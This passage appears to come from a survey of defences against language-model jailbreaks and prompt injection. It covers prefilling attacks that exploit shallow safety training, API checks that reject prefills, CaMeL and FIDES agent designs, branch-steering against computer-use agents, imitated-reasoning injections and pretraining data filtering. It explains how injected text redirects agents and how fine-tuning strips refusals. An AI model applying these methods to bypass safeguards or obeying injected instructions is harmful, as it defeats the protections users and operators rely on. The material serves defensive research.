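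### Restrictions that the proofs don't reach

Wolf and colleagues' theorem concerns what a model writes, and the theorems about filters concern whether software can recognise harmful content. None of them applies to limits on what the system can do. If an assistant has no way to make payments, a prompt that gets past its training and every filter still can't make it send money.

Vassilev counts approval workflows and safety interlocks among the guardrails his theorem covers. But a program can refuse all payments above $50 by comparing two numbers, without proving anything about the prompt that led to the request.

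Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security. They adapt access controls that assign every user, model and tool a level of trust. A tool follows instructions only from a source at its own level or higher.

Franco and Gershenson's results do apply to some restrictions on agents. If an agent can write and run any code, a list of banned programs will be incomplete, because infinitely many programs do the same thing. A developer can avoid this by not letting the agent run code, or by running the code where it can't reach anything valuable. Franco and Gershenson also prove that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together, so checking each agent's permissions in isolation isn't enough.

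Withholding tools doesn't help when the harm is in the text itself, as with instructions for a weapon. The developer then has to remove the relevant knowledge or restrict who can use the model. Removing the knowledge completely would make Wolf and colleagues' α zero, so their theorem would no longer apply.

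## Removing the option to start the model's answer

To prevent one kind of jailbreak, several companies now reject any request in which the caller has written the first words of the model's answer. This check is as simple as refusing a payment above $50, which a program can do by comparing two numbers, whatever prompt led to the payment. It is a good test case for small restrictions because its rule is exact and researchers have also tried to solve the same problem through training.

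### What prefilling was for

Programs send a language model the conversation so far through an application programming interface (API). The conversation is a list of messages, each labelled as the user's or the assistant's (the model's), and the model writes the next one. If the last message is labelled as the assistant's, some services have the model continue it as an unfinished answer. Developers call this prefilling.

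Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide for programmers from the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, recommended starting the model's answer for ordinary work. Starting the answer with an opening curly bracket made Claude skip the introduction, which could break a program expecting only JSON, a data format that programs can read. Starting it with a character's name in square brackets helped Claude stay in role during a long story.

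An attacker can use the same feature to begin the answer to a harmful request with words of agreement. Rewording attacks sometimes ask the model to write such words itself, which it can refuse to do, but a prefill puts them in the answer before the model starts writing.

### Why the first words matter so much

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They called this shallow safety alignment. The probability that a model writes a particular harmful answer is a product:

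P(answer) = P(first words) × P(rest, given the first words).

Training can make harmful answers very rare by reducing only the chance that the model starts one. Suppose it cuts that chance to 1 in 1,000 but leaves a 1 in 2 chance that the model continues a harmful opening. The model then writes a harmful answer about once in 2,000 tries, so it looks safe. If a caller supplies the harmful opening, the chance rises to 1 in 2.

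Qi and colleagues looked for this pattern in Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, two small open models that are now very old. On 330 harmful instructions, the chat version of Llama began 96% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The team then took the base versions, which had no safety training, and started their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% on Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% on Gemma, which made the base versions look nearly as safe as models with safety training.

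They also measured where safety training had changed the models. At each position in a harmful answer, the trained model gives every possible next token t a probability P(t), and the base model gives it Q(t). The Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ P(t) × log(P(t) / Q(t)),

adds up over all tokens how far the two models differ, and is zero if they agree. It was much higher at the first few positions than later on.

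Ordinary training methods are likely to give a model little training in refusing once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't begin explaining a crime and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores answers the model writes itself, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening for the developer to penalise.

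When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama's chat version completed it harmfully 42% of the time. The rate was 57% with 40 tokens and zero without a prefill.

The later study *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that a model's internal representation of a request as harmful was just as strong when a prefill made the model comply as when the model refused. Restoring the harm signal in the first half of the answer partly restored refusal, but restoring it in the second half did almost nothing, so the weak point extends beyond the opening token. Blocking the answer's attention to the prefill raised refusals by 21 percentage points. A model without safety training depended on the prefill in the same way, which suggests that prefilling works through the general tendency to continue a text rather than by specifically switching off a safety mechanism.

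Both causes proposed in *Jailbroken* therefore seem to apply. The aim of continuing the text conflicts with the aim of refusing, and training hasn't covered refusals that start partway through an answer. More training can address the second cause directly.

### Teaching models to recover

Qi and colleagues wrote training examples that paired 256 harmful instructions with refusals. Half the time, the response began with 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before breaking off into the refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests with the model's original answers to preserve its behaviour on those requests.

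| Attack on Llama 2 7B chat | Success before | Success after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefill of 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG (automated search) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling with altered settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The last two rows matter because those attacks don't write the model's answer. GCG searches for a string that makes an agreeable opening likely, and altered sampling settings can produce such an opening by chance. Training the model to recover from these openings helped against all three attacks, which is the expected result if they exploit the same weakness.

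Retraining reduced the model's quality slightly. On ordinary instructions, its win rate against a fixed reference model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. But that test contains few borderline requests, so it doesn't show how many harmless questions the retrained model would refuse. Qi and colleagues warn that future adaptive attacks may defeat their method. At the remaining 2.8% success rate, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within 25 tries, if the tries were independent.

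Newer methods try to extend this effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared its staged training with a standard method that learns from pairs of good and bad answers. Across three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe answers about three times as strongly in total. Between tokens 20 and 100, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded, average suppression was 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with the standard method. *INSEP* (2026) trains refusal against 86 different openings and tests it on others, so a model can't pass by memorising a phrase.

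Chat models use special tokens to mark the start of the assistant's turn. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) shows that inserting these tokens again partway through an answer reveals whether the model classifies the text as harmful, much more clearly than the answer's wording does. The signal gets stronger as a harmful answer gets longer. A company that runs the model could use it to stop a harmful answer even at a late stage, but someone who runs the model privately could leave the step out.

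Many open models still lack effective protection against prefills. In *Sockpuppetting*, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) found that a few easily written prefills jailbroke two of three small open models on most requests, but the third on far fewer.

### Rejecting the request at the interface

The other response is to check the label on the last message. If the message is labeled as the assistant's, the service returns an error without running the model. The check uses only the label, so the message's wording makes no difference.

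Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) announced on 5 February 2026 that the new Claude Opus 4.6 did not support prefilling, but gave no reason. The *migration guide* for Claude Sonnet 5 confirms that Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 reject prefills, and the *migration guide* for Claude Fable 5.1 confirms the same for Fable 5 and 5.1. The *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists prefills among the settings that cause an error. For Claude Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October 2026, the *Claude Platform release notes* say only that a prefill "can" return an error.

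Anthropic may have had motives besides security. It introduced the restriction together with a recommendation to let Opus 4.6 decide when to reason before answering, and a prefilled answer is hard to combine with reasoning first.

OpenAI has been more open about its reason. An OpenAI engineer told a programmer that the company had no plans to allow prefilling because it "gets around some of our policy/safety training", according to Kien Do, a developer at the security company Trend Micro. The engineer added that he wished OpenAI could release it, since it was so useful for writing prompts.

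In 2026 Do tested what different services did with such requests.

| Service | What happens to a prefill | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Rejected since release on 5 February 2026 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's own API | Rejected | Do |
| Amazon's Bedrock, with DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 8B | Rejected | Do |
| Google's Vertex AI | Accepted for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, rejected for Claude Opus 4.6 | Do |
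| Microsoft's Azure, with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Accepted | Do |
| Ollama, vLLM and TGI, programs for running models privately | Accepted by default | Do |

Each of the seven listed models that accepted prefills failed at least twice in 420 attempts. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% on GPT-4o mini to 15.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it was zero on the three models behind a check.

These rates are a poor measure of what prefilling adds, because Do's article doesn't report how often the same requests succeeded without a prefill, and most of the successful attacks also used a made-up persona. The attacks' goals included revealing the system prompt, and the published examples of malicious code are textbook demonstrations. The article also says Trend Micro tested 11 models but lists 10.

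An API may also accept a prefill without the model continuing from it. In one published example, GPT-4o started a new answer instead of continuing the supplied text. Azure may have treated that text as a finished message, which would help explain GPT-4o's low rate of 1.4%.

### What the check closes

On a service that enforces the check, no prefill reaches the model, whether it is in English, Zulu, verse or code. The three zero results in Trend Micro's tests are therefore much stronger evidence than the same result from a filter tested on 420 known attacks. They follow from how the service works and don't depend on which 420 prefills Do chose.

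The check works only if the service applies it on every route to the model and reads the label correctly. A programmer can inspect both, as with parameterised queries. For this input, the check passes the tests of variants and adaptive attacks that most of the trained filters failed.

The class is wider than prefilling, though, if it is defined as all attacks that work because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. The check blocks one way of getting the model to begin, but GCG and requests for an agreeable opening can still exploit the same tendency. Recovery training weakened several of these attacks but stopped none completely in Qi and colleagues' main tests on harmful instructions. The two defences work well together, since the check removes the easiest route and training reduces the harm from the others.

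### Where prefilling still works

A company that rejects prefills on its own API may not control every other service that offers its models. Do, for example, reached Claude Sonnet 4 through Google's service and GPT-4o through Microsoft's. But the restriction can also apply when another company offers the model. The user cormierjohn reported the same error for Claude Opus 4.7 in *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, a post on the forum of Databricks, a data company that offers Claude to its customers.

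When Anthropic removed prefilling from new models, it left the feature available on some older ones. This kept existing programs running, but it also left the weakness in those older models until their retirement. Anthropic scheduled Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on 30 November 2026.

The check can't protect an open model from the person running it, who can remove the check. That person can also get harmful answers without a prefill by retraining the model. Qi and colleagues trained Llama's chat version on 100 harmful examples, and after six small updates the share of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 88%. The updates had the largest effect on the model's predictions for the first few tokens of an answer. When the team limited how much training could change the predictions for the first five tokens, similar training produced harmful answers only 4.6% of the time. A company that lets customers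 retrain its models could impose that limit, but a person with a copy of the model can ignore it.

The check also covers only the last message. A program normally sends the earlier conversation with each request, so a caller can invent earlier answers and end with a user message. Anthropic's newest models check part of this history. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if a program changes an earlier message and then sends back reasoning that the model wrote after that message. A caller who sends no reasoning would probably avoid this error, and the company doesn't describe the rule as a defence against jailbreaks.

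### What honest users lost

Trend Micro recommends the check partly because, according to Do, it has "no impact on normal usage". But programmers report that some programs had accidentally been sending conversations that ended with an assistant message, and the new models rejected them.

Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes silent failures and malformed requests in Agno, a toolkit for building agents. Agno fixed them on 2 April, eight weeks after the release of Opus 4.6, by adding a user message to conversations that ended with an assistant message. In *Bug*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reported that Claude worked for several turns and then crashed with the prefill error, after using 130 credits and producing nothing useful. The user suspected that Antigravity was putting an assistant message last.

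These failures are easier to fix than a classifier's false positives. The same request always fails, the error message gives the reason, and a programmer can solve the problem permanently by correcting the order of the messages. When a classifier blocks an honest user's request, the user may have to guess which words caused the block.

Anthropic offers two main substitutes:

- **Structured outputs.** The programmer specifies which data fields the answer must contain, and the service guarantees that the answer follows that format. Anthropic introduced this in a public test in November 2025 and made it generally available for three models on 29 January 2026, a week before it released Opus 4.6.
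- **Instructions in the system prompt.** The programmer asks for a format, a role or an answer without an introduction. The model usually complies, but it can still refuse a harmful request.

For data, structured outputs are better than starting the answer with an opening bracket, which only encouraged Claude to finish the JSON correctly. However, organisations that manage their own encryption keys can't use structured outputs with Fable 5.2, and Anthropic tells them to check the format in their own code. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that programs can no longer force that model to call a particular tool, which was another way to control the format. It directs developers to structured outputs or to a strict setting that guarantees the format of any tool call the model makes.

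Writers of interactive fiction can use only the second substitute. They can ask Claude to stay in character, but they can no longer write the first line of its answer.

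## Agents built so that outside text cannot give orders

In some agent designs, ordinary software records where each piece of text came from and limits what that text can influence, whatever it says. These designs don't have to recognise an injection, which the filters and trained models that Nasr and colleagues tested couldn't do reliably. A service can similarly reject a prefill without reading it, because the label on the message shows who supplied it.

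The best-known example is CaMeL, the 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues for Google DeepMind. It builds on an earlier proposal of Willison's.

### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, wanted an assistant that could update a to-do list from an email without obeying a line in the email that told it to delete everything. He divided the work between two models:

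- The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but it never sees outside text.
- The quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. Willison assumes that an injection could take it over at any moment.

A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between the privileged and quarantined models. Suppose the user wants a summary of the latest email. The privileged model outputs a command to fetch the email, and the controller stores the email as $VAR1. The privileged model then outputs a command to summarize $VAR1. The controller sends the email to the quarantined model, stores the resulting summary as $VAR2 and displays it to the user. The privileged model handles only the variable names, so an instruction in the email never reaches a model that could act on it.

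Willison made one exception, allowing the quarantined model to return a choice from a fixed list, such as an email category, because the controller can check that the answer is on the list.

He called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build, and the protection fails if a single programming mistake lets outside text reach the privileged model. An injection can also make the quarantined model send the user a message, for example one asking them to copy a block of scrambled private data and paste it into a website.

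### Sending Bob his document

Debenedetti and colleagues found a further flaw, which Willison (2025) explains using their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. A file of meeting notes contains Bob's address and the document's name.

In Willison's two-model design, the privileged model plans to find the notes, get the name and address from the quarantined model, fetch the document and send it. If an attacker has added a line to the notes that gives the attacker's own address as Bob's, the quarantined model returns that address and the document goes to the attacker. The assistant takes exactly the steps the user wanted, but one of them uses a false address.

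CaMeL handles the same request as follows:

1. The privileged model turns the request into a short program, in a restricted form of the Python language, before any model has read the notes.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the notes and labels them with where they came from and who may read them.
3. When the program needs a fact from the notes, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which must answer in a set format such as an email address.
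4. The interpreter labels the answer as derived from the notes. Anything computed from an untrusted value is untrusted too.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a small function that examines the tool, its inputs and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

An email policy might allow messages only to trusted addresses. If the recipient's address comes from the notes and isn't already trusted under the user's policies, the interpreter can prompt the user before sending anything.

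| What the added line in the notes attempts | Willison's two models | CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make the assistant delete the user's files | Fails, because the plan has no such step | Fails for the same reason |
| Replace Bob's address with the attacker's | Succeeds | The policy blocks the message or the user must approve it |
| Name a different document that Bob may not read | Succeeds | A policy that compares the recipient with the document's permitted readers blocks it |
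| Name a different document that Bob may read | Succeeds | Can succeed if the policies trust Bob's address and don't check the document's name |

The problem in the last row is usually minor, but it shows that CaMeL's protection against false values is only as good as its policies.

### What the design guarantees

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control-flow integrity from data-flow security. Control-flow integrity means that outside text can't change which actions a program contains, their order or the conditions for taking them. Data-flow security means that outside text can't manipulate the inputs to those actions or the values that the conditions test.

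The separation of the two models provides control-flow integrity. Let q be the user's request and d everything that outsiders have written. The privileged model writes a program P from q alone, so for every possible d,

actions taken ∈ paths through P(q).

A path is a sequence of actions that the program's branches and loops allow. If the program includes a test such as "if the notes mention a deadline", d can determine which branch runs, but it can't add an action that appears in no branch.

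Data-flow security depends on the labels and policies. The combined guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The user's request is trustworthy. If the user pastes a stranger's text into it, the privileged model reads that text.
- The interpreter and tools work correctly, and the labels mark every source an attacker could have written to as untrusted.
- The policies forbid every harmful combination of tool and input.

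Under these assumptions, CaMeL closes the class of injections that make an agent take an action outside its plan. Neither rewording an injection nor knowing exactly how the defence works helps the attacker. No other design for language models has come as close to the parameterised query, which also fixes a command's structure before accepting untrusted data.

The guarantee doesn't cover every attack. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists three gaps: trust in the initial prompt, manipulated output, and side channels, which let an observer infer private data from how the system behaves. Even without an attacker, the privileged model may misread the request and write a program the user didn't want.

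### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with injections planted in the data. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compared several defences using GPT-4o, now an old model. They couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so they used its published figures. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a newer run of CaMeL, using released code that the makers of a rival system had adapted.

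| System | Attacks succeed | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 57.7% | 83.0% | 50.0% | Bhagwatkar and colleagues |
| CaMeL, published figures | 0% | 53.6% | 54.5% | Bhagwatkar and colleagues |
| Sanitizer | 0% | 74.1% | 69.2% | Bhagwatkar and colleagues |
| CaMeL, adapted run | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (29.9%) | 195 of 629 (31.0%) | *SecureClaw* |

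Both sources report that no attack got through CaMeL and that it failed at many ordinary tasks, but their counts of those failures differ. The adapted run had to fit CaMeL to a different interface, which may have caused some of the failures, and the people who ran it had a competing product to compare it with. CaMeL also uses more computation. Debenedetti and colleagues report that it used a median of 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

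The sanitizer in the table is their own, much simpler defence. A language model rewrites whatever a tool returns and removes anything that looks like an injected instruction. In these results, the sanitizer stopped every attack and completed far more tasks than CaMeL.

CaMeL's zero follows largely from its structure, while the sanitizer's depends on a model noticing each injection. The filters in *The Attacker Moves Second* also depended on this, and they failed. Bhagwatkar and colleagues themselves argue that AgentDojo's attacks are too weak and that a simple defence can easily get a perfect score on it. On another benchmark, attacks still succeeded against the sanitizer 16.3% of the time, although some of those attacks only called harmless tools.

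So AgentDojo is a poor test of whether CaMeL is safer than a good filter, but a fair test of what it costs.

### FIDES, which can look at outside text for a price

CaMeL's privileged model writes its whole program in advance, so it must anticipate anything it might encounter. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which chooses one action at a time and can adapt as it goes.

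FIDES gives every piece of data two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part was, and only people who may read every part may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

Its two basic policies forbid the following:

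- The agent may not take a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, if untrusted data influenced the decision. Developers can extend this to all the action's inputs or exempt some, such as the body of a message.
- The agent may not send information to anyone outside its list of permitted readers.

Developers can apply either policy or both, depending on the tool.

When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES hides it from the planning model in a variable, as Willison's controller does. The model may read the variable, but the whole conversation then counts as untrusted, and the agent can no longer take actions that require trust.

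FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model's answers. Suppose the user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The planner can have the quarantined model answer only yes or no. A policy can permit the agent to act on this answer because an attacker can't fit a new instruction into a single bit. The attacker can still get a fake event into the calendar by writing a fake meeting request.

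Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo. They counted 152 genuinely successful attacks against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off, and none with them on. Hiding text in variables therefore wasn't enough, because without the policies the planner could still open a variable and follow instructions in it.

The next table gives the percentage of harmless tasks each agent completed, using GPT-4o.

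| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with the policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with the policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Some of the loss occurred because GPT-4o handled variables poorly. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

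A better model can't recover the rest so easily. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, so a system that stops the agent from taking orders from outside text has to fail or ask for permission. By Costa and colleagues' count, the right actions depended on the contents of the data in 44% of the banking tasks but only 5% of the office tasks. How much FIDES limits an agent therefore depends heavily on what people want the agent to do.

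Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. If two versions of the agent's data differ only in their secret parts, applying the same sequence of steps to both must produce identical public parts. Because the definition holds the sequence fixed, it doesn't cover what an observer learns from the agent's choice of sequence. The same leak remains in ChatGPT's link rules. Costa and colleagues accept it because a stricter rule would forbid almost any public action after the agent had read something private.

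In one banking test, the user asked the agent to change the password if there had been a suspicious transaction. The agent saw a large payment, judged it suspicious and changed the password without reading the payment's description. This broke no policy, because the amount counted as trusted data. FIDES controls what may influence an action, but the agent can still make a poor decision based on trusted data.

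### Counting approvals

An agent that can't prove an action safe can ask the user. Willison expected this to go badly, because people learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. In 2025 he added that Troy Hunt, a security researcher, had just fallen for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Debenedetti and colleagues list users' fatigue with such requests among CaMeL's limitations and say that prompt injection isn't fully solved.

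Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that tests like those above are unfair to designs such as FIDES, because the secured agent has to finish each task without help while the ordinary agent can take every action without approval. Real products don't give agents that freedom. GitHub's Copilot Chat, for example, can read files on its own in a popular code editor but must ask before using other tools. A system that can show that some actions comply with policy needs to ask only about the others.

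They therefore measure the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k approvals:

TCR@k = (tasks completed with k approvals or fewer) / (all tasks).

On AgentDojo, basic label tracking cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing task completion. The paper's own agent, PRUDENTIA, also gives the planning model the policies so that it can avoid breaking them. PRUDENTIA needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES, and it needed none on WASP, a set of web tasks.

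PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text. If an email contains ten jobs for the agent, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. But a mistaken approval can then do more harm. If the user vouches for a malicious email, the agent can follow its instructions, and the policies that require trust no longer block them.

Kolluri and colleagues made these counts without users, assuming that a person would approve each necessary action in a harmless task. The study therefore shows that people would see fewer questions, but not that they would answer them more carefully.

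Microsoft has since put the idea into Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on 20 May that FIDES was available there. For developers who use it, labels automatically follow content through tool calls. This is the clearest deployment so far, though the defence is still far from being used in most agents.

### When the agent uses a mouse

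Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are a harder case. A tool for sending email has a named field for the recipient, so a policy can check the recipient. A mouse click has only coordinates, and the same click might close a window or delete a file depending on what is on the screen at that point.

A planning model that can't see the screen also has to prepare for every screen that might appear. Foerster and colleagues had such a model write programs that repeatedly describe the screen, test a guess such as "a cookie notice is visible", and then act. These programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls on AgentDojo.

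This version of CaMeL was tested on OSWorld, a set of ordinary computer tasks. Of the 339 tasks that a script could grade, the small open model UI-TARS completed 60 without protection. Inside CaMeL, with a stronger model writing the programs, it completed 51 on the first attempt and 77 within three.

Foerster and colleagues say large models keep up to 57% of their performance under this design, but that figure also relies on repeated attempts. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection, the protected version completed 62 within five attempts but only 31 on the first. Repeated attempts help a user only if there is a way to tell which one worked. Still, the protected agent did better than many people had expected, since they thought an agent that plans without seeing the screen would fail almost completely.

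CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. A FIDES version used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the whole history to the planning model again at every step.

Injected text could not add actions to the programs, but Foerster and colleagues found that attackers could choose among the actions already in them. The researchers call this branch steering. Most of the programs have a routine step for closing cookie notices, so the attacker puts a fake notice inside an advertisement. The model that reads the screen reports the notice's position, the program clicks on it, and the browser opens the attacker's site. The team tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and using a second model as a check, but versions of the attack got past both defenses.

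They had left CaMeL's policies out of this test because a click gives a policy little to check. Later work tries to give policies more to check. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents COBRA, which inspects the web requests and tool calls that result from an agent's actions. With an approved map of a website, COBRA can distinguish between operations on the same site, which a list of permitted sites can't do. It can't yet assess the meaning of free text or detect when a valid request has a harmful effect, and it doesn't cover programs that act through other channels.

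### Somebody has to write the policies

A policy for Bob's document is easy to write, but real organisations have rules that depend on what happened earlier or must happen later. CaMeL checks each tool call only when it is about to run.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example from a team that responds to security alerts. Suppose a rule says that an agent must have approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If the agent's program contains no approval step, CaMeL finds out only when it reaches the disconnection, perhaps after a long and expensive investigation. CaMeL also has no natural way to express a rule that something must eventually happen, such as

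Always(open(ticket) ⇒ Eventually(closed(ticket))).

CaMeLoT checks such rules before the program runs. It converts the program into a map of every path it could take and uses an established verification tool to search for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it describes the path to the privileged model, which tries to repair the program. The map treats loops as if they could run any number of times, so CaMeLoT can reject some safe programs.

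It can also use a language model to draft formal rules from plain language. This saves work, but an interpreter will enforce a mistaken rule as strictly as a correct one. Willison, who has worked on software security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies himself and is nervous about any system that asks ordinary users to do it.

### Simpler rules for builders

Developers who can't build an interpreter can still restrict what an agent combines. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) works through ten applications, from a simple operating-system assistant to agents that write software. Each of its patterns bars the agent from arbitrary tasks and limits it to a structure that an injection can't easily exploit. The reason, according to a passage reproduced in Conffab's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, is that general-purpose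 agents are unlikely to offer "meaningful and reliable safety guarantees" as long as both agents and their defences depend on current language models.

The paper's claim is bleak for companies selling general-purpose assistants. CaMeL and FIDES partly address the problem by putting the defence in ordinary software, but the tasks they can no longer complete are mostly open-ended, which is consistent with the claim.

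Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published on 31 October 2025, is simpler still. Willison (2025) writes in *New prompt injection papers* that his "lethal trifecta" was one of its inspirations. Applied to the trifecta, a limit of two would prevent an agent from having private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out all at once. For example, an agent that reads private email and strangers' web pages couldn't send anything.

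A developer can check a rule like this by listing the agent's tools. But the rule is much less selective than CaMeL, which can let an agent have all three and block only the calls that break a policy. A limit of two also leaves some harm possible, because an agent that reads untrusted text and can post messages could post an attacker's lies even if it holds no private data.

Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* gives designers a useful rule of thumb, which is to assume that an attacker, or the model's own mistake, can cause anything that a user's prompt can cause. A designer who follows it will first withhold any tools the agent doesn't need, then think about how to guard the rest.

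### Harm without a forbidden action

Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an injection can manipulate the quarantined model under FIDES. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague, and one of the emails might tell the quarantined model to leave out a warning from the bank. The agent would send a summary, as the user asked, but the summary would be misleading. An injection could also produce a biased product comparison or a made-up meeting date.

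Costa and colleagues point out that a stricter policy could prevent this by requiring that an action's inputs be trusted too. The agent then couldn't send anyone a summary of untrusted emails, even an accurate one. Without that policy, the false summary is most dangerous when somebody acts on it, since they may have permissions the agent lacks.

These designs also do nothing to prevent jailbreaks. CaMeL and FIDES both treat the user's request as trusted, so if the user asks for malware, only the model's training and filters can block the request.

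### Training models to tell orders from data

The alternative is to train the model to distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should treat only as information. If this worked perfectly, an agent could read anything, adapt its plan freely and write honest summaries. Nasr and colleagues broke StruQ and MetaSecAlign, two attempts at such training, but their results don't explain why models confuse the two kinds of text.

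*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, a June 2026 paper discussed by Willison (2026), suggests a reason. Chat services mark each piece of text to show whether it comes from the developer, the user or the model's own reasoning, but Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that models seem to rely more on how the text is written than on these markers. In one attack, the user adds a passage that imitates the model's private reasoning and claims that the rules permit the request under some absurd condition. The small open model gpt-oss-20b could mistake the passage for its own reasoning and comply.

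The researchers then reworded the attacks to keep their meaning but no longer sound like a model's reasoning. The average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. So large a drop is good evidence that the attacks had worked mainly because of their style. The researchers expect defence against injection to remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models can genuinely perceive roles.

Willison takes the study as confirmation that models can't reliably make the distinction, but it supports only the narrower claim that the models tested don't. Training might still be able to teach it, and has clearly helped, as Claude Opus 5's results in Gray Swan's tests suggest. But CaMeL's designers can state which actions an attacker can't cause, and a low attack success rate isn't enough to support a statement like that.

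The two approaches protect against different failures, so a developer has good reason to use both. CaMeL prevents an injection from adding a bank transfer to a request for a summary, even if the quarantined model obeys the injection. CaMeL's structure does not prevent that model from writing a false summary or returning the wrong address for Bob, but a model that resists injections is less likely to do either.

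## Models trained without the dangerous knowledge

CaMeL and FIDES limit what an agent can do. A developer can also limit what a model can tell an attacker by keeping documents that contain dangerous knowledge out of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text from a huge collection. A jailbreak may still make the model agree to answer, but it can't extract facts the model never learned.

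### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on language models they trained from scratch. They tried to keep the models from learning the subject matter of WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on topics such as virology and bioterrorism. Experts wrote the questions as a harmless stand-in for real weapons instructions.

Their filter had two stages:

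1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Software searched every training document for these terms and kept those with fewer than two, which was about 92% of them.
2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents and picked out the hazardous ones.

Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. In the main part of pretraining, the team was cautious and removed every document the list flagged, which came to 8.4% of the total. They used the classifier only in one version of the final, more specialised part, where it reduced the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5.0%.

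Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did no better than chance on the dangerous subjects when they had to rate each possible answer separately. Filtering also lowered their scores when they could compare the answers, but by less than Circuit Breakers did, which is one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke. O'Brien and colleagues found no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

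However, the unfiltered model had little expertise to begin with. The team stopped training it once it passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, where always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone, so the comparison is fair, but it is weak evidence about how filtering would affect a model with expert knowledge.

Anyone with a copy of an open model can also train it further on the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues did this for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, and the filtered models still resisted. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, usually failed within several hundred steps. The team doesn't consider 10,000 steps many, since an attacker who can run 100 can easily run thousands more. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting good data. Making the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000,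 and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

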